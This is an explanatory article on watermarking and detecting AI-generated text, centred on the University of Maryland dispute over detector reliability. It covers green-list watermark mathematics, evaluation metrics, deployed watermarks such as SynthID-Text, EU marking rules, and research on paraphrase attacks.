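# Watermarking and detecting AI-generated text: the University of Maryland research and the dispute over reliability

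## The Maryland groups, the kinds of detector and how errors are counted

AI-text detection means deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given passage. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have produced prose that readers often cannot tell from human writing. Teachers want detection to enforce coursework rules, social media platforms want it to catch bots and fake reviews, and companies that train language models want it to keep machine text out of their training data.

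An influential part of the argument over whether detection works took place at the University of Maryland. Tom Goldstein's group built a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's owner puts into text during generation, and later Binoculars, a detector for text without a watermark. Soheil Feizi's group, in the same computer science department, showed that rewriting AI text gets it past many detectors, and proved a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do. A third computer scientist there, Furong Huang, took a position between the two groups.

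### The researchers and TRAILS

Goldstein and Feizi both have ties to the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which the university announced on 4 May 2023 in *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). The National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST, the US standards agency, support it with a $20 million award. Maryland leads the institute, and Morgan State University and George Washington University have been members from the start. In August 2026, Ventsias (2026) reported a fourth round of seed grants, just over $515,000 for five teams, and listed Cornell as a fourth member university. None of the five projects is about detecting AI-written text.

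Goldstein is a co-principal investigator of TRAILS, one of the scientists responsible for the award. His group acknowledges the TRAILS grant in all three of its papers on detection, along with military research programmes, Capital One, Amazon and Open Philanthropy. The university called Feizi a member of TRAILS in a 2023 article, *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools*, but his group acknowledges other NSF, Navy and NIST awards and not the TRAILS grant. The label "TRAILS research" therefore fits Goldstein's papers better than Feizi's.

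Four papers appeared between January and April 2023. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the watermark in January, more than three months before the university announced TRAILS, and won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. On 17 March Feizi's group posted *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which attacked the watermark and several other detectors. Later that month *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different safeguard, and on 10 April Huang's group posted *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*.

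In June, Goldstein's group released *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether watermarks survive rewriting. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) posted *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* in January 2024 and presented it at the same machine learning conference that year. The Feizi paper appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, with a longer title that includes the phrase "stress testing". In the abstract, Sadasivan and colleagues point to "potential vulnerabilities in current detection systems in the presence of an attacker", which is much more guarded than Feizi's public statements two years earlier.

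### How a language model picks its next token

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, meaning words or fragments of words, and typically has 50,000 of them or more. At each step it takes in the prompt and all the text so far and computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

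Here lₖ is the score of token k and pₖ its probability, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anyone who controls the scores can change them before the draw to favor certain words, as the Maryland watermark does.

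Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are before a token is drawn. For the toy vocabulary, the standard formula, −Σ p ln p, gives 0.83. The maximum would be 1.10, if all three tokens were equally likely, and the minimum 0, if one token were certain. Entropy in real text varies between these extremes. It is low after "Barack", where the next token is almost always "Obama". Kirchenbauer and colleagues also give the sentence about the quick brown fox and a routine line of code that sums an array as examples of low entropy. A person and a machine will continue such text in nearly the same way, so nobody can tell from the continuation which one wrote it.

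Perplexity is calculated from the same probabilities, but for a finished text. One runs a model over the text, notes the probability it assigned to each token that came next, and averages the negative logarithms. This average is the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity. If the model assigned every token a probability of one fifth, the perplexity would be 5, the same as if each token had been picked at random from five equally likely options. Using Falcon-7B-Instruct, a small open model, Hans and colleagues measured a log-perplexity of 0.67 for the US Constitution and 3.30 for an unreleased Bob Dylan song, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 27.

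Low perplexity, which means a model can easily predict the text, is an unreliable sign of a machine author. Machine text tends to be more predictable to models than human text, but the U.S. Constitution also has very low perplexity because it appears so often in training data that models have largely memorized it.

### Watermarks, post-hoc detectors and retrieval

In their paper on reliability, Kirchenbauer and colleagues call detection methods proactive if the model's owner has to act while the model is generating text, and post-hoc if they work from finished text without the owner's help.

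Watermarking is proactive, meaning that the model's owner biases the choice of tokens by a rule as the text is generated. Anyone who knows the rule can later check a text for the bias without running the model. The weak point is adoption, since, as Sadasivan and colleagues observe, every major provider would have to use a watermark to stop cheats from switching to a model without one.

Post-hoc detectors work without anyone's cooperation. Many are trained classifiers. OpenAI, for instance, further trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the output of its GPT-2 model from other text. A classifier like this needs new examples whenever a new model appears. Zero-shot detectors avoid this by using a general statistic, such as perplexity, instead of training on text from the models they are meant to detect. One of them, DetectGPT, relies on the fact that a model usually assigns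 a higher probability to a passage it generated than to slightly altered versions of it.

All post-hoc detectors rely on natural differences between machine and human text, and in early 2023 they performed poorly on newer models. Krishna and colleagues found that GPTZero, a commercial product, detected fewer than 15% of unaltered AI texts, and they advised against using it.

Their own proposal was retrieval, in which the model's owner stores everything the model writes in a database and a checker searches it for passages that match a suspect text. Retrieval is also proactive, but it doesn't alter the text, and it can match passages by meaning even after they have been reworded. It reduces users' privacy, because the owner has to keep a record of their conversations.

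Someone can also use the database for spoofing, which means making text that a model did not write register as that model's output. For example, a teacher who wanted to frame a student could ask the model to paraphrase the student's essay. The paraphrase would go into the database, and the student's original would then match it. When Sadasivan and colleagues tried this, it worked every time.

### False positives, true positives and AUROC

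A detector usually gives a text a numerical score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the text counts as machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that score above the threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of AI texts that do. Both Maryland groups also use the statistical terms type I error, for a human text flagged as AI, and type II error, for a missed AI text. A higher threshold flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

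Suppose a university runs a detector on 10,000 essays that students wrote unaided. At a false positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 100 of them, and at 0.01% it wrongly flags one. Now add 100 essays written by a language model, of which the detector catches 90. At the 1% rate, 100 of the 190 flagged essays are students' own work, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. At the 0.01% rate, one of the 91 flags is wrong.

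A false positive rate also applies only to the kind of writing it was measured on, so a detector with a low rate on news articles can have a high one on student essays. Hans and colleagues cite earlier work by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test.

To measure a detector's performance with one figure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers often plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve. This area is the AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

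The area weights every false positive rate equally, including rates that no school would tolerate. The part of the curve below a 0.01% false positive rate takes up one ten-thousandth of the plot's width, so performance there can change the AUROC by at most 0.0001. If 100 of the 10,000 human essays scored higher than every AI text and the other 9,900 scored lower than every AI text, the AUROC would be 0.99, but the detector would catch no AI text at any threshold strict enough to accuse fewer than 100 students.

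Hans and colleagues found a real case close to this while testing pairs of models for Binoculars. Two configurations had the same AUROC, 0.9968, but at a false positive rate of 0.01%, one caught 20.9% of the AI texts and the other caught 0.32%. They conclude that AUROC alone is inadequate for judging detectors, and they report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% instead.

A false alarm rate under 0.01% is the right standard for accusing people, but it is hard to verify. One of the test sets has 2,500 human news articles, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.04%. To score under 0.01%, the detector must flag none of them, and even zero errors in 2,500 is compatible with a true rate of about one in a thousand.

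Feizi's group mostly reports true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%, and the June 2023 watermark paper relies largely on AUROC. The two groups' main figures can therefore seldom be compared directly.

### What Feizi and Goldstein said in 2023

Feizi was the more pessimistic about detection. "You can never reliably say that this sentence was written by a human" or by an AI, he said in the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023), because the two kinds of text have become so alike. He said an upper bound fundamentally limits detectors, and he thought reliable ones were very unlikely ever to appear. He also said that a paraphrasing tool lowers even the best detector's accuracy from 100% to that of a coin flip. His group's published figures are more mixed, and some trained classifiers in its tests still worked fairly well after the text was rewritten.

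He worried most about false accusations, because the accused often have no way to disprove them, and he thought students whose second language is English were more likely to face them. Still, he did not want to abandon detectors. He thought they needed to be harder to break than they were, but not foolproof.

Huang agreed with Feizi about the detectors of the day but expected more data to improve them. Feizi's remark concerned a single sentence, while Huang's group recommended judging whole paragraphs or documents. A slight statistical difference may be clear in a text of two thousand words even if nobody could find it in twenty.

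Goldstein shared the concern about false accusations, but it led him to a different conclusion. University of Maryland writers reported that he preferred watermarks because they are extremely unlikely to lead to a false accusation. A watermark detector looks for signs of a rule that human authors do not use to choose their words. Researchers can therefore calculate in advance how often human text would fit the rule by chance, and that rate does not depend on whether the author writes like a native speaker. Goldstein accepted that watermarking could succeed in practice only if companies such as OpenAI cooperated on a standard implementation.

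His group was then nearly as pessimistic as Feizi about detecting AI text without a watermark. In January 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote of post-hoc detectors, "Ultimately language model progress may make detection infeasible". A year later the group released a post-hoc detector called Binoculars. After it won a university invention prize, Abhimanyu Hans, the master's student who is first author of the paper, told the University of Maryland that "we can have detectors that actually work". He and his colleagues had tested it on text from ordinary use and offered no guarantee against someone trying to fool it, whereas Feizi's coin-flip comparison was about text that someone had deliberately rewritten.

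## How the green-list watermark is written into text and detected

Kirchenbauer and colleagues watermark text by dividing the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every step and slightly raising the model's scores for the green tokens. No single green word looks odd to a reader, but over a few dozen words the surplus of green tokens becomes too large to be due to chance.

Two numbers set the strength of the watermark: γ (gamma), the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and δ (delta), the amount added to each green score. To produce one token, the software does the following:

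1. It runs the model as usual to get a score for every token.
2. It puts the previous token through a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a random-looking number, and uses that number to start (or "seed") a random number generator.
3. With this generator it splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but the same previous token always leads to the same split.
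4. It adds δ to the score of every green token and leaves the red scores alone.
5. It turns the altered scores into probabilities with the softmax formula and draws the next token.

The new token then becomes the input to the hash, so the lists change from word to word.

The paper starts from a simpler "hard" rule, under which the model may never choose a red token. This makes detection very easy. If half the vocabulary is green, someone who doesn't know the rule will break it on about half of their tokens, and their chance of writing 16 tokens without breaking it is 1 in 65,536. But the hard rule damages predictable text. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the model cannot write the name.

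Adding δ instead of banning tokens solves most of this problem. Because softmax takes the exponential of each score, adding δ multiplies a green token's weight by e^δ, which is 7.39 when δ is 2. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and only one is green, their weights change from 1:1 to 7.39:1, and the green token's probability rises to 88%. If "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99% after "Barack", and all the alternatives are green, the weights change from 99:1 to 99:7.39, so "Obama" still has a probability of about 93%.

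The model can therefore still write "Barack Obama", but the name gives almost no evidence of a watermark. "Obama" is equally likely to be on the green list or the red list, and the model will nearly always choose it either way. Averaged over the possible green and red lists, the token after "Barack" is green about 52% of the time, compared with 50% without a watermark. Where many tokens are equally likely and half of them are green, the watermarked model chooses a green token 88% of the time.

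### Counting the green tokens

For each token in a text, the detector hashes the previous token, rebuilds the green list for that position and checks whether the token is on the list. It needs the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the hash rule and γ, but not the model, the prompt or the value of δ. Checking therefore takes little compute, and it works on excerpts as well as whole documents.

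The statistical test starts from the assumption that the writer did not know the rule. Each token then has a probability γ of being green, and the number of green tokens among T behaves like the number of heads in T tosses of a weighted coin. Its average is γT. Each toss adds γ(1−γ) to the variance, so the standard deviation is √(Tγ(1−γ)). The z-score is the distance between the actual count and the average, measured in standard deviations:

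z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the number of green tokens expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The watermarked texts in the Maryland tests had 159.5 green tokens on average, a z-score of about 8.4. The researchers set the threshold at z = 4, or 129 green tokens out of 200. Under a normal distribution, the expected false positive rate at that threshold is about 3 in 100,000. Much shorter passages can also exceed the threshold easily. One 36-token example, with γ = 0.25, had 28 green tokens where 9 would be expected by chance, and the probability of getting that many by chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

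These probabilities hold only if the tokens' colors are independent, and repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack" once, it is green every time. In a human-written text of 200 tokens where one such green pair appears 40 times, the other 160 tokens contribute 80 green ones on average. The expected count is therefore 120 and the expected z-score is 2.8, even though the text has no watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector count each repeated sequence only once. Hashing several previous tokens instead of one also helps, because longer sequences recur less often.

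### Tests on OPT-1.3B

The group tested the method on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta. They cut news-like web texts short, had the model continue them, and collected about 500 continuations of roughly 200 tokens for each setting. With random sampling and a threshold of z = 4, the detector caught these shares of the unedited watermarked texts:

| δ | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 72.9% |
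| 2 | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 100% |

The detector flagged none of the 500 human-written texts at these settings, but that sample is too small to confirm the predicted false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

Nearly all the misses at δ = 2 came from predictable text. The detector caught all 375 texts outside the quarter with the lowest entropy. One of the missed texts was a hockey report full of dates and time zones, with a z-score of 2.4. In another, the model had repeated a newspaper's wording almost exactly, and the z-score was −1.13, slightly below the average for human text.

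The paper also predicts this effect mathematically, using a variant of entropy called spike entropy:

S(p, m) = Σₖ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability of token k, and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ (about 0.76 for γ = 0.5 and δ = 2). A token with a large share of the probability adds less to the sum than many small tokens with the same total share. If the average spike entropy of a text is S, the expected number of green tokens is at least

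γ·e^δ·T·S / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

The OPT-1.3B texts had an average spike entropy of 0.807. The formula guarantees at least 142 green tokens out of 200 at that entropy, and the group counted an average of 159.5. The guarantee falls to exactly 100, the number expected by chance, for completely predictable text and rises to about 176 for text with the greatest possible entropy.

A larger δ makes the watermark stronger but pushes the model toward words it rates as less likely. The Maryland researchers measured the resulting loss of quality as perplexity, calculated with a larger model, OPT-2.7B. Perplexity rose with the strength of the watermark, and a small green list, with γ at 0.1, gave one of the best compromises between strength and quality. Quality suffers mainly at tokens of moderate entropy. If one token is nearly certain, the model writes it anyway, and if all tokens are equally likely,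 a green one is as good as a red one. The researchers also proved that the expected log-perplexity of a token grows by at most a factor of 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ. With half the vocabulary green, that factor is 4.2 at δ = 2 but about 75 at δ = 5, so the bound is of little use for strong watermarks.

Beam search, in which the software follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most likely, avoided most of the loss in text quality. With eight continuations, the software could look for a fluent sentence with many green tokens. The average z-score then exceeded 5 after 35 tokens at δ = 2 and γ = 0.25.

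### Public rules and secret keys

A developer can publish the hash rule so that a school or social media platform can run the detector itself, but then anyone can look up which words are green and replace them. The developer can instead mix a secret key into the hash and keep the detector on its own server, where users can submit texts. It must then watch for people who submit many slight variations of one passage to find out which words affect the result.

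Even if the green lists are secret, someone can infer some of their words by collecting a model's output and counting which words follow a given word unusually often. To reconstruct every list by brute force, an attacker would have to submit |V|^(1+h) tokens to the detector, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and h is the number of previous tokens in the hash. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this is 2.5 billion tokens if h is 1 and 125 trillion if h is 2. But a larger h makes the watermark more fragile, since changing one word also changes the lists for the next h positions. For the basic method, Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest an h of 2 or 3. They also propose switching at random between several keys and making each word green under exactly half of them, so that no word is favored on average.

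### Google's SynthID-Text

Google was the first to use a text watermark in a mass product. Google DeepMind (2024) announced SynthID for text in May 2024. By October, when the company made the software public, the Gemini chatbots were using it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). The *Nature* paper on the method, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, divides a watermark into three parts: generating a random seed, using the seed to choose a token, and scoring the finished text. SynthID-Text takes its seed from a key and the preceding tokens, much like the Maryland watermark, but uses the seed differently.

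The Maryland software changes the probabilities and then draws a token. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that SynthID-Text draws several candidates from the unchanged probabilities and chooses among them in a knockout tournament. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom number for each candidate, and the candidate with the higher number advances. More rounds give a stronger watermark. The detector recomputes these numbers for the tokens in a text and averages them. A high average suggests that the text is watermarked.

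The "Barack" example shows the difference. Suppose that "Obama" has a probability of 99%, a single alternative has the other 1%, and the tournament is one match between two candidates. Both candidates are "Obama" 98.01% of the time. In another 1.98% of cases, only one candidate is "Obama", and it wins half of those matches, so its probability is still exactly 99%. The Maryland method at δ = 2 lowers that probability to about 97.7%, averaged over all colorings of the two tokens. Researchers call a watermark "distortion-free" if it leaves the probabilities intact, as this tournament does. SynthID-Text also has a distorting mode with a stronger signal.

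The guarantee covers only one response at a time. If the key never changes, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike than they would without the watermark. The tournament also cannot mark text where the model has only one plausible next word. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that it affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On computer code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, but detection was close to guessing. Code is often as predictable as the word after "Barack", which leaves little room for a watermark, whether it shifts the probabilities or keeps them intact.

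### The EU marking rules

OpenAI had also built a text watermark by 2024, but decided not to release it. European law has since given developers a reason to use one. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to a timeline by Switas.

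The Act does not prescribe a technique. On 10 June 2026 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice, announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). By August about 190 organizations had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. To prepare the code, the Commission had ordered *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), which it published on its website on 8 May. An independent expert wrote the one on text, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), which does not give the Commission's official view.

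The code generally requires at least two layers of marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata. The law firm Freshfields notes that free-form text needs only one layer, because plain text cannot carry metadata. Signatories may also log what their models write, which resembles the retrieval that Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023, but another law firm, PLMJ, points out that logging alone does not satisfy Article 50. In practice, watermarking is therefore the main way to comply for ordinary text. Signatories also commit to providing a means of detection.

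### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text. In *How Claude's text watermark works*, published on 14 August 2026, the company traces the approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and gives the EU law as its reason for using it. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before August. The watermark applies worldwide, and users cannot turn it off, but for six of the older models it may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings. Detection is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organizations.

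OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that it marks eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and that API customers elsewhere can opt in. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company is giving researchers access to detection first.

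Of the watermarks now in large products, OpenAI's textGrain is the closest to the Maryland design. It divides the vocabulary into pseudorandom blocks, like the green and red lists, but keeps the model's probabilities intact on average. It also limits how far the key may determine each choice, so that the same prompt can still produce different answers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated that this makes very predictable text harder to identify than under Aaronson's scheme, in which the key determines the next token completely. Let Δ be the total probability the model gives to all tokens except the most likely one. In long unedited texts of n tokens, the basic form of textGrain becomes undetectable if Δ shrinks faster than 1/√n, while Aaronson's watermark remains detectable until Δ shrinks faster than 1/n. For 10,000 tokens, those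 two quantities are 1% and 0.01%.

Outsiders can check little of this. The Maryland group published its rule and the false positive rate that follows from it, but Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September that no company had disclosed how it calibrates its detector. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key, using a published test for words the model favors after particular contexts. The test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten initial configurations, although Anthropic says the model has one. A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable's word choices, and none in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests and the refusals clustered in certain contexts. Anthropic later added watermarks to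 the other two models, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size without any refusals.

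## What rewriting does to a watermark

The detection rates given so far are for text exactly as a model wrote it. A cheating student or a spammer can reword the text before anyone checks it, and both Maryland groups measured how much of the watermark remains after rewording.

In January 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues began by calculating how edits would affect the watermark. If 1,000 tokens are written under the hard rule, with half the vocabulary green, every token is green and the z-score is 31.6. An attacker who knows the rule and changes 200 tokens can create at most 400 red ones, because each new token can be red and can also change the green list so that the next token becomes red. The remaining 600 green tokens still give a z-score of about 6.3. An attacker who doesn't know the rule creates only about 200 red tokens on average, which leaves the z-score near 19. The researchers concluded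 that removing the watermark from a long text generally requires changing about a quarter of its tokens or more.

Only 19 more worst-case changes would bring the z-score from 6.3 to below the threshold of 4. The attacker needs even fewer changes under the soft rule, because it allows some red tokens to begin with. The OPT-1.3B texts at δ = 2 were about 80% green, and in 1,000 tokens of such text, about 120 worst-case changes would bring the score below the threshold. A paraphrase can easily change far more than a quarter of the tokens.

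### Why a paraphrase keeps part of the watermark

In the basic method, a token's color depends only on that token and the one before it, so the token keeps its color if a rewrite leaves the pair intact. Tokens in new pairs are green only as often as they would be by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out in their June 2023 paper that people and models nearly always reuse some phrases and long words when they paraphrase, and a long word often consists of several tokens.

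If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 55% of the tokens in the original text are green, and a quarter of the pairs survive, then the rewritten text is about 32.5% green, compared with 25% in ordinary human writing. This difference is too small to notice in a paragraph, but the evidence accumulates over several pages.

To calculate how many pages, let ε be the relative surplus of green tokens, so that a text of T tokens has γT(1 + ε) green ones. Subtracting the γT expected by chance leaves γTε. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(Tγ(1−γ)), gives the z-score:

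z = ε·√(γT / (1−γ))

Solving for the length gives

T = z²(1−γ) / (γε²)

With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, detection takes 48/ε² tokens. The example above has an ε of 0.3 and needs about 530 tokens. An ε of 0.2, where 30% of the tokens are green, requires 1,200. Halving ε to 0.1 quadruples this to 4,800.

At these lengths the average z-score is exactly 4, so the detector would still miss about half of the texts. Catching 95% of them takes roughly twice as much text. The formula also assumes that ε stays the same however long the text is. If a rewrite removes the whole surplus, the detector can't reliably catch the text at any length.

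The thesis *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) explains that hashing several previous tokens makes the watermark more fragile but improves the text. Goldstein's group partly avoided this trade-off with a version that hashes each of the four preceding tokens separately and uses only the smallest result. If a rewrite replaces two of the four, the list still has a 50% chance of staying the same. Combined with other changes, this version survived paraphrasing better than the original watermark and produced equally varied text.

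### What Goldstein's group measured

For the June paper, the group watermarked text from LLaMA, an open model from Meta, and had two other language models paraphrase it. Before paraphrasing, the AUROC was above 0.999. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for passages of about 200 tokens, but it stayed above 0.85. For 600-token passages, it stayed above 0.9, even though one model shortened them to about 500 tokens and the other to about 300.

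Human writers removed more of the watermark than the models did. The researchers asked 14 computer science graduate students to reword a chatbot's watermarked answers to evade the detector while keeping the meaning and length, and the three most successful won $100 gift cards. On average, the detector's score passed z = 4 after about 800 tokens, or 500 words. Two of the students were caught after about 250 tokens, while one skilled writer did not write enough text to be caught.

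The experiment's conditions made detection easier. The watermark was much stronger than usual, with δ at 4, and the researchers chose only passages with an initial z-score above 9. They also pooled all the passages that a student had reworded, so the 800 tokens came from several short answers rather than one essay. A teacher with a single page of reworded text would have much weaker evidence. Readers also tended to prefer text without such a strong watermark, choosing the unwatermarked answer 109 times out of 177 in a separate comparison.

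The group also pasted pieces of watermarked text into human writing. Their paper reports two incompatible results for this test, and both remain in the version published in 2024. The summary of findings puts the AUROC above 0.95 when 150 of 600 tokens carry the watermark, but the main text puts it below 0.85 for the same share and length. The summary's figure fits the z-score formula better. If half of the watermarked tokens are green, 150 of them raise the expected z-score of the whole text to 3.5, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99. With only 60 watermarked tokens, or 10% of the text, the expected z-score is 1.4 and the AUROC about 0.84. The lower figure therefore probably comes from the test's 10% condition.

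For such mixed documents, the group designed a windowed test called WinMax, which finds the continuous stretch of text with the highest z-score. If the 60 watermarked tokens in this example are consecutive, that stretch has an expected z-score of 4.5. Searching many stretches produces more high scores by chance, so WinMax needs a higher threshold, which the researchers set by testing unwatermarked text. WinMax clearly beat the ordinary test when only 10% of the text was watermarked and performed about the same otherwise.

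Finally, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared watermarking with three alternatives, using texts that were originally 1,000 tokens long:

- Retrieval was as good as watermarking or better on paraphrased text. Krishna and colleagues had reported that it found 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts at a false positive rate of 1%.
- RADAR, a classifier that its developers trained against a paraphrasing model, was reasonably effective on paraphrased text.
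- DetectGPT did poorly in every test. It even rated long paraphrased texts as more human than the human ones.

Watermarking did better than all three when the AI text was only a small part of a human document. Adding human text makes a document less similar to anything in the retrieval database, but a longer watermarked passage always adds more green tokens. The group concluded that researchers should judge detectors by how much text they need, and that watermarking was the most reliable method by that measure.

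### What Feizi's group measured

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the same watermark on news-style passages of about 300 tokens. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, a detector with a 1% false positive rate caught more than 99% of the unedited passages. After a language model paraphrased the passages once, the detector caught 81% or 55%, depending on the model. After two paraphrases it caught fewer than half in every setting, and after five it caught fewer than 20%. For passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did no better than chance after repeated paraphrasing.

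Paraphrasing also weakens detection methods that don't use green lists. In another test, detection of a distortion-free watermark fell from 98.8% to 53.2% after one paraphrase and to 26.4% after five. Retrieval held up after one paraphrase, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five. Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that both the green-list watermark and retrieval can be spoofed.

These results matter only if the paraphrased text is still usable. Human raters scored a sample of 20 passages and their paraphrases from 1 to 5. For one of the two paraphrasing models, 89% of the paraphrases scored 4 or 5 for grammar and quality, and 70% for preserving the content. (The paper's introduction gives 77% for content, but that figure covers only the second paraphrase.) For the other model, the figures were 88% and 83%. An automatic question-answering system could answer at least 95% of questions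 from the paraphrased passages, compared with 97% from the originals.

The journal version's abstract calls the loss of quality slight "in many cases", which is fair, but the passages that best evaded detection were also among the least faithful to the original. With the first model, only 61% of the fifth versions scored 4 or 5 for content, and even a 4 allowed small factual errors. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) raised a similar doubt about retrieval. When retrieval fails to match a heavily paraphrased text, it may have missed a true paraphrase, or the text may no longer mean the same thing as the original.

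### How both results can be true

| | Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Sadasivan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 200 to 1,000 tokens; about 800 pooled tokens per human writer | about 300 tokens |
| Paraphrases | one | up to five |
| Main measure | AUROC | true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
| Result | above 0.85 at 200 tokens, above 0.9 at 600 | 55% or 81% after one paraphrase, under 20% after five |

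Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure. If the scores of human and AI texts follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 catches only about 30% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 catches about 19%. Feizi's results after a single paraphrase are therefore no worse than the minimum that Goldstein's group reported.

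The number of paraphrases explains most of the rest. Suppose each paraphrase keeps a quarter of the remaining token pairs. The second paraphrase then reduces ε from 0.3 to 0.075, which raises the length needed for z = 4 from about 530 tokens to about 8,500. Later paraphrases probably remove a smaller share, because a name or technical term that survives one rewrite is likely to survive the next. But a 300-token passage is already too short to reach z = 4 after the first paraphrase.

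The groups also assumed different attackers. In January 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues assumed that an attacker had only models much weaker than the watermarked one, and that rewriting with them would make the text worse. They argued that someone with an equally good model would have no reason to use the watermarked one. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a user may want the watermarked model for its better answers and need another model only to reword them. Rewording is the easier task, and in the test of the distortion-free watermark, a model about half the size of the original did the rewording. Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for a determined cheat, though many people who use AI text will edit it lightly or not at all.

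Each group conceded much of the other's case. Goldstein's group wrote that sufficiently motivated attackers can break watermarks, and valued them mainly for tracking text that nobody is trying to disguise. Feizi's group accepted that watermarks could be more reliable for longer texts, but did not think length would make them foolproof. They also argued that an ideal paraphraser, which picks at random among all texts with the same content, would remove any watermark. Goldstein's group answered that nobody had built such a paraphraser.

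### Can any watermark resist a determined attacker?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that an attacker can succeed without an ideal paraphraser. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without seriously damaging the text. A weak watermark withstands only certain changes, such as a limited number of edited words. Strong watermarks are impossible, they showed, if two assumptions hold:

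- The attacker can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often leave the answer just as good, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

The proof assumes that a detector must rarely flag text from other writers, which means that watermarked texts are a small minority of the good answers to a prompt. An attacker who moves at random among good answers will therefore almost certainly end up with one without a watermark. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even need to know which watermark the model uses.

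The first assumption is easy to accept, since a model that can write a good essay can usually recognize one. The second is harder to check because nobody can survey all the good essays on a topic. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues removed three watermarks from text written by a small open model. The average z-score for the Maryland watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original texts only slightly, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. This average covers only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

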